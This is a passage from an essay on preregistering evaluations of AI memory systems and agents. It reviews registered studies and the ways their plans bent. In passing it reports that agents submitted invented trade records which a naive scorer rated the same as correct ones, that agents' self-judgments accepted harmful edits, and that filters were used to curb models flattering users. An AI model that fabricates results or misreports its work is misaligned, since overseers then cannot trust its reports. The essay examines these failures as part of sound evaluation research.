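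In machine learning, *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposes questions for researchers to answer in advance. It also favours registered reports, in which reviewers accept or reject a study before its results exist. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a short template that targets data-dependent decisions and accidental reuse of the test set, both constant dangers in tuning a memory system. Workshops at the NeurIPS conference tried something close to registered reports in 2020 and 2021, with reviewers judging proposals before researchers ran the experiments. Bell and Kampman see a practical benefit in reviewing proposals first, because early feedback is worth more as computing gets more expensive.

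The most recent proposal, Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), covers behavioural experiments in which language models take the place of human participants, in settings such as economic games and moral dilemmas. These experiments leave researchers many choices, as studies of people do, but without the money and time that each extra condition takes with human participants. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are also inexpensive to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to choose. As a demonstration, Vaccaro ran 2,430 specifications of a test for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one well above the usual human range.

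Evidence that preregistration changes what researchers publish is weaker than its supporters suggest. Vaccaro cites three studies for the claim that preregistered work tends to report smaller effects and more null results. One of them, by van den Akker and colleagues (2024), compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered and did not find either difference, though the preregistered studies did have larger samples.

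### From behavioural experiments to benchmarks

Memory tests fix the questions but usually not the answering model, prompts, embeddings, budget or judge, so they are closer to Vaccaro's experiments than to the safer benchmarks. Most of Vaccaro's template therefore applies to them. It covers exact model versions with access dates, the full text of every prompt, limits on tokens and retries, the evaluator's model and instructions, and a rule for refused or malformed answers. It also covers how many prompts and models the researchers tried before registering.

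A benchmark tester can hold out some questions and so does not have to rely on readers' trust alone. Vaccaro points out that a behavioural experiment has no test set to hold out.

The table lists the choices a plan for a memory or scaffold test must specify and the effect each choice had in published tests.

| Choice | What the plan should state | What an open choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions for answering and for writing memories, with settings | Full context trailed retrieval by 31 points with one model and led by 14 with another |
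| Prompts | The full text, with one answering prompt for all systems | A better prompt helped lift a full-context baseline from about 73% to 93% |
| Baselines | Names, settings and how much tuning each gets | Fourteen versions of verbatim retrieval scored from 37% to 61% |
| Embeddings | The model used on each side | Mem0's lead of 10 questions became a deficit of 1 |
| Retrieval budget | Items and tokens, with a rule for matching them | A-Mem went from 9 points behind to 2 ahead |
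| Judge | Model, version, instructions, and a rule for partial answers | Two sets of instructions differed by 4 points on the same answers |
| Question categories | Which ones count, in both the correct answers and the total | One set of answers gave anything from 57% to 99% |
| Test turn | Which turns, and how to combine them | One system led by 5 points at week 3 and trailed by 12 at week 9 |
| Exclusions | What happens to crashes, refusals and skipped questions | A limit on write size gave Mem0 0 out of 20 |
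| Runs | The number, and when to add more | A 3-point gap appeared in one run and was absent from another |
| Primary outcome | One comparison, one measure, one test, and the smallest gain that matters | Nine comparisons from one study ranged from −5 to +16 points |

The last row matters most, because a plan with ten equally weighted outcomes lets the researcher emphasize whichever one succeeds. The claim "Our system improves long-term memory" is too vague to be proven wrong. A usable version names the system, baseline, conversations, token budget and judge, and states that the gain must exceed, say, 3 points, with an interval calculated over whole conversations.

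Studies that examine how an agent behaved, not only whether it succeeded, need further entries in their preregistration. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present *Transect*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for reading long agent transcripts. They list the judge model, the marking rubric and the unit of analysis (such as a tool call or a whole chain of actions) among the analyst's choices. The analyst defines the categories of behaviour in a reusable file, and the tool records which judges and settings produced each label. Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement among judges does not make the labels correct.

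### A registered test of extracted facts

In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, Sharma and Lall (2026) ran what they believe is the first preregistered non-inferiority test of conversational memory. They asked whether a system needs a language model to extract facts from a conversation, or whether selecting the right raw messages is enough.

Their raw-text system stores each message with its date. For each question, it finds the 30 messages with the most similar embeddings and sends them to Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. Jev estimates how likely each message is to help answer the question, and the system puts the most promising ones first. The comparison system, engram v2, uses GPT-4o-mini to extract facts and then selects among them in the same way, so the two systems differ mainly in what they store.

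Sharma and Lall did all their development on one LoCoMo conversation. They then tested on five conversations they had never run, using 778 questions after excluding the adversarial ones. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the answers, using Mem0's prompts. The plan matched the number of tokens that each system gave the answering model, which came to three facts (251 tokens) for engram v2 and six messages (265 tokens) for the raw-text system.

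A non-inferiority test asks whether a cheaper method is worse by more than a stated margin. An ordinary test can't settle that, because finding no significant difference may only mean that the sample was small. The plan set the margin at 5 points. With d as the average difference per question, s as its standard deviation and N as the number of questions, the raw-text system passes if

d − 1.645 × s / √N > −5 points

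The raw-text system got 69 questions right that engram v2 got wrong, and engram v2 got 73 right that the raw-text system got wrong. The difference is −4 out of 778 questions, or −0.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the per-question differences is about 43 points. The lower bound is therefore −0.5 − 1.645 × 43 / √778, or −3.0 points, so the raw-text system passed.

The first author then graded the answers to the 142 questions where the judge had accepted only one of the two, without seeing which system had written which. The plan had no rule for partial grades, which some answers received, so the paper reports a strict count and a lenient one.

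| Marking | Raw messages minus extracted facts | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, as registered | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Human, partial answers count as wrong | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Human, partial answers count as right | −2.6 | −4.7 |
| Judge, with Llama 3.3 70B answering | −0.3 | −2.9 |

The gap was wider under human grading because the judge had graded the raw-text system's typically short answers more leniently than engram v2's lists. Sharma and Lall conclude that studies comparing systems with different answer styles should report the judge's agreement with human graders separately for each system.

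### Reranking and the size of the budget

The same study may explain why *SmartSearch* found that ranking decides whether retrieval works, while *Fidelity Before Structure* found that reranking adds little. Sharma and Lall measured how much Jev's reranking added to plain similarity search when the model read different numbers of messages. On LoCoMo the gain was 17.4 points with three messages, about 8 with six, and 1.5 with twenty. On LongMemEval it fell from 9.1 points with three messages to 1.1 with twenty.

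This is probably because ranking matters less once most of the 30 candidates fit, as the comparison of MemPalace and HippoRAG also suggested. SmartSearch had room for about 62 of 431 candidates, and Fidelity Before Structure kept 15 of 30, so their results differ in the direction this explanation predicts. But the pipelines differ in many other ways, and Sharma and Lall present the explanation as an interpretation.

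The size of the budget also affects the main comparison.

| System | Small budget: tokens | Small budget: correct | Large budget: tokens | Large budget: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages, similarity search | 254 | 68.6% | 826 | 76.1% |
| Raw messages, reranked by Jev | 265 | 77.0% | 496 | 77.6% |
| engram v2 (extracted facts) | 251 | 77.5% | 1,238 | 82.4% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 129 | 68.5% | 839 | 78.7% |
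| Full context | – | – | 23,631 | 78.3% |

The plan specified the small budget for the main test and the larger budgets for descriptive results only. At the large budget, engram v2 led the reranked raw messages by 4.8 points, so the raw messages would have failed if that comparison had been the main test with the same margin. Researchers can preregister a budget in good faith and still largely determine the answer by which budget they choose.

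The pattern also goes against the simplest theory of why extraction helps. If extracted facts helped by packing more information into less space, their lead should have been largest at 250 tokens, but there was almost no lead there. However, the large-budget systems did not read equal amounts, and the raw-text system could rarely fill its twenty places because it discards messages that Jev rates as irrelevant. Sharma and Lall then tried a version that searches 150 messages and keeps the top 47 without a cut-off. It scored 81.5% with 2,000 tokens, close to engram v2. They rightly label it a hypothesis to test on new data, because they designed it after seeing how the original failed on these questions.

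### How well does that registration hold up?

Sharma and Lall deposited an amendment to the plan after seeing two of the secondary results. By then they knew that the reranked raw messages, one side of the main comparison, scored about 77% on the test questions. They did not know engram v2's score, and the amendment did not change the main test or its margin, so knowing the first score could not help the raw messages pass.

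The amendment matters more for the claim about LongMemEval. It added a run on all 500 questions, a new test of reranking against similarity search, and a rule for deciding whether the findings hold on that benchmark. In the original plan's small sample of 70 questions, reranking gained 2.9 points (p = 0.77). The added test found the 9.1-point gain. The rule also required that Mem0 not do significantly better on 30 questions, but with so few questions only a large deficit would have been significant. Because engram v2 never ran on LongMemEval, the study provides no evidence about whether its extracted facts help with long histories.

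The researchers built the comparison system themselves, which they argue gave them every reason to make it strong. They chose it because it had been the most accurate system on their development conversation. The figures support them, since the raw messages beat Mem0 by 8.7 points at a similar token count and would have easily passed a test against it. The study lacks a comparison with a strong extraction system built by somebody else.

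The first author, who built both systems, also did the grading and might have recognised their answers even without labels. But the grades went against the paper's own finding, so a wish for that finding can't explain them. A more serious gap is that the author graded only the questions on which the judge had accepted one answer and rejected the other. By the published counts, the judge accepted both answers to another 530 questions, which nobody checked. Under the lenient marking, the raw messages would have missed the 5-point margin if three of those 530 were really wins for engram v2. Unchecked errors could equally have gone the other way.

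The researchers set the margin at 5 points because that was half the gain from reranking on their development conversation, but a user choosing a system wouldn't care about that reason. With a margin of 3 points, the raw messages would have narrowly failed even with the judge's marks. A reader who prefers a different margin can apply it to the published bound.

The five test conversations are also a small sample. Sharma and Lall resampled whole conversations and got a bound of −2.3, which is tighter than the question-by-question bound and probably too tight for so few conversations. The published scores for each conversation give differences of +2.5, −4.0, 0, −2.6 and +1.9 points, and a t-test on these gives a bound near −3.1. The main result still holds at that bound.

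The headline cost ratio also reflects a choice about which costs to count. Raw messages cost 3,061 times less to store than engram v2's facts. When reading and answering are included, the difference falls to about 26 times per question at LoCoMo's ratio of messages to questions, and to about 7 times for a user who stores one message per question.

The registered finding that extraction added little at a budget of about 250 tokens still stands. The researchers also predicted in their plan that raw messages would trail on multi-hop questions, but raw messages came out 2 points ahead. Without preregistration, the researchers could have left that prediction out of the paper.

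### How plans bend

Several other teams registered plans for agent studies in 2026 and disclosed what happened to those plans. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) is the most instructive case. Agents in its benchmark collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The team registered the hypothesis that faults harm agents more when they worsen during a task than when they stay constant with the same average.

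The first reported run departed from the registered plan by using a different score and a scaffold that left the models only one decision, whether to retry or skip after a fault. The models skipped in none of 120 attempts. The experiment found no effect, but it had almost no chance of detecting one.

The team then ran the test as registered. GPT-5 did slightly worse under growing faults, by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.034), while Llama and Claude showed no significant effect. This confirmed the hypothesis, because the plan required an effect in only one frontier reasoning model. But the registered scoring script checked the format of a submission and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. When the researchers compared GPT-5's submissions with the true records, the effect disappeared.

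The plan had committed the study to a bad measure. Its decision rule was also loose, because testing three models and accepting one success makes a false positive more likely. A standard correction for three tests would have raised p from 0.034 to about 0.10. To their credit, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report the confirmation under the registered rule and then explain why they don't believe it.

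Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, registered experiments on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests. Chen changed two parts after pilot runs. One experiment was to include an agent from another company, but that agent never got stuck in 120 pilot attempts. The plan had a stopping rule for this case, so Chen dropped the agent, which halved the experiment. Another part called for 200 attempts in which the agent had stopped making progress, but only 106 existed, so Chen used them all. Neither change gave Chen much room to favour a conclusion.

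Chen's hypotheses held up less well than the design. Chen expected that translating a tool's error messages into Chinese would have the largest effect on how often the agent got stuck, but it had the smallest effect of the three translations tested. Switching the simulated customer from English to Chinese doubled the rate at which one agent got stuck in the shopping tasks (from 6.5% to 13.2%) and more than halved it in the airline tasks (from 9.7% to 4.3%). Registration made it harder to leave out either result.

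But preregistration did not prevent the largest error in the study. After each conversation, the benchmark's scoring function overwrites the database with the correct solution and does not restore it. Chen's software then scored the attempts a second time using the overwritten database, so many agents received credit for changes they had never made. Correcting the error cut the success rate across 4,320 planned attempts from 94.3% to 65.5% and moved the top-scoring agent to third place. Even a careful plan would have committed the study to this error if it had specified the same scoring code.

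*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) departed the most from its plan. In the study, an agent repeatedly edits a sign-up page, and an evaluator decides whether to keep each change. Park and Choi compared three evaluators: the agent's own opinion, a stronger model that reads the files, and a simulator that counts sign-ups. They wrote down hypotheses and thresholds before measuring but never completed the formal freeze that their own document required.

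They also redefined the main outcome. The draft counted an accepted change as an error only if it left sign-ups exactly the same. Every useless change accepted on the agent's own opinion or by the stronger model had reduced sign-ups, so all three evaluators had an error rate of zero and the main hypothesis could not be decided. When the researchers also counted changes that reduced sign-ups, the error rates were 56% for the agent's opinion and 44% for the stronger model. The new definition is clearly more sensible, and the paper reports both, but the main result depends on a change to the plan.

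A smaller change deserves more suspicion. Park and Choi hypothesized that the stronger model would perform within 5 percentage points of the simulator when success was visible in the files. In the first run, the model's error rate was 17%. They then found that the software had cut off part of the model's input. After they fixed this and gave the model extra information, its error rate was 0%. The fault was real, but the unfavorable result gave them a reason to look for it, and they might have missed a fault that favored the hypothesis. They describe the study as an exploratory pilot, with three repetitions per evaluator, and left some registered hypotheses untested.

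Researchers can also keep to their plans when the result is disappointing. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested filters that decide which stored memories a model may see, to make it less likely to flatter the user or bring up irrelevant facts. Their plan for one filter required failures to fall by at least 10 points, with no task losing more than 3 points of accuracy. Failures fell by 8.8 points (p = 4 × 10⁻¹²), and accuracy at using the user's preferences fell by 6.0 points. Without the plan, they could easily have made the drop in failures their headline result because the p-value was so small. Liu and Ding report that the filter missed both requirements, and they flag the later analyses that were not separately registered.

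### Secret piloting on public questions

Most people worry that a team can run its experiments before preregistering them. LoCoMo and LongMemEval are free to download and a run costs little, so a team can test 24 configurations in private, register the best one, and then run it again as if for the first time.

Selection still inflates the result of the second run. Suppose three quarters of the variance in the invented example comes from how well each configuration happens to suit these particular questions, and the rest from randomness between runs. The best of the 24 worthless configurations gains about 5.8 points on average. Rerunning it on the same questions replaces the random part but keeps the lucky fit, so the registered result would still average a gain of about 4.4 points. On new questions the average gain would be zero.

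Vaccaro answers that the plan should disclose the pilot history, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it. Another objection is that shared code makes registration unnecessary, because anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces the final configuration but not the ones the team abandoned.

Held-out data gives stronger protection than preregistration, because even a team that wanted to cheat would gain nothing from private trials on other questions. Sharma and Lall show how to do this with a public benchmark by holding out five of its conversations, though readers still have to trust that nobody ran them early. The five were also not entirely new, because other teams had published results on all ten conversations in the benchmark, and the answering and judging prompts came from Mem0, whose own results cover the same ten.

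Sealed test sets remove the need for that trust. An organiser keeps the questions private, runs each submitted system and publishes the score. This is harder with memory products because many run in their vendors' cloud. The vendor receives the conversations and questions as soon as the test starts, so the organiser would need fresh material for each round. Repeated submissions also leak information about the test set through the scores. Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2015, the reusable holdout. A team submits its score on the development data, and the organiser returns that score unless the score on the sealed data is clearly different, in which case the team gets the sealed score with some noise added.

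### Exploration, and models that disappear

Building a memory system is mostly trial and error, so researchers can't preregister the ideas they come up with along the way. Psychologists have also questioned whether preregistration suits computational modelling at all. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the tuning method when the settings can't be known in advance, or running preliminary experiments and keeping them clearly separate from the test. Vaccaro allows staged plans with rules such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%.

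I think the objection applies to building a system but not to the performance claim that follows. A team can spend months tuning on development conversations without registering anything. But the abstract's claim that the system beats a baseline by a given number of points is a prediction about other conversations, and the team can register that comparison in an afternoon.

Models change within months, so a slow review could outlast the model under test. Chen could not regenerate the 4,320 attempts, partly because the provider offers no permanently fixed model versions, and had to replay the recorded actions. But a registered test need not be slow or expensive. Sharma and Lall's log of changes covers two days in September 2026, and they recorded model costs of about $31. Registered reports would take longer because they wait for reviewers.

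A plan can also remain useful after the model it names is outdated if the researchers publish it with their code and every answer. Sharma and Lall did so, and their second answering model reused the stored passages from the first. Another team could repeat the test with a current model by changing little more than the model's name. However, the team would need new conversations because the results for the original five are public.
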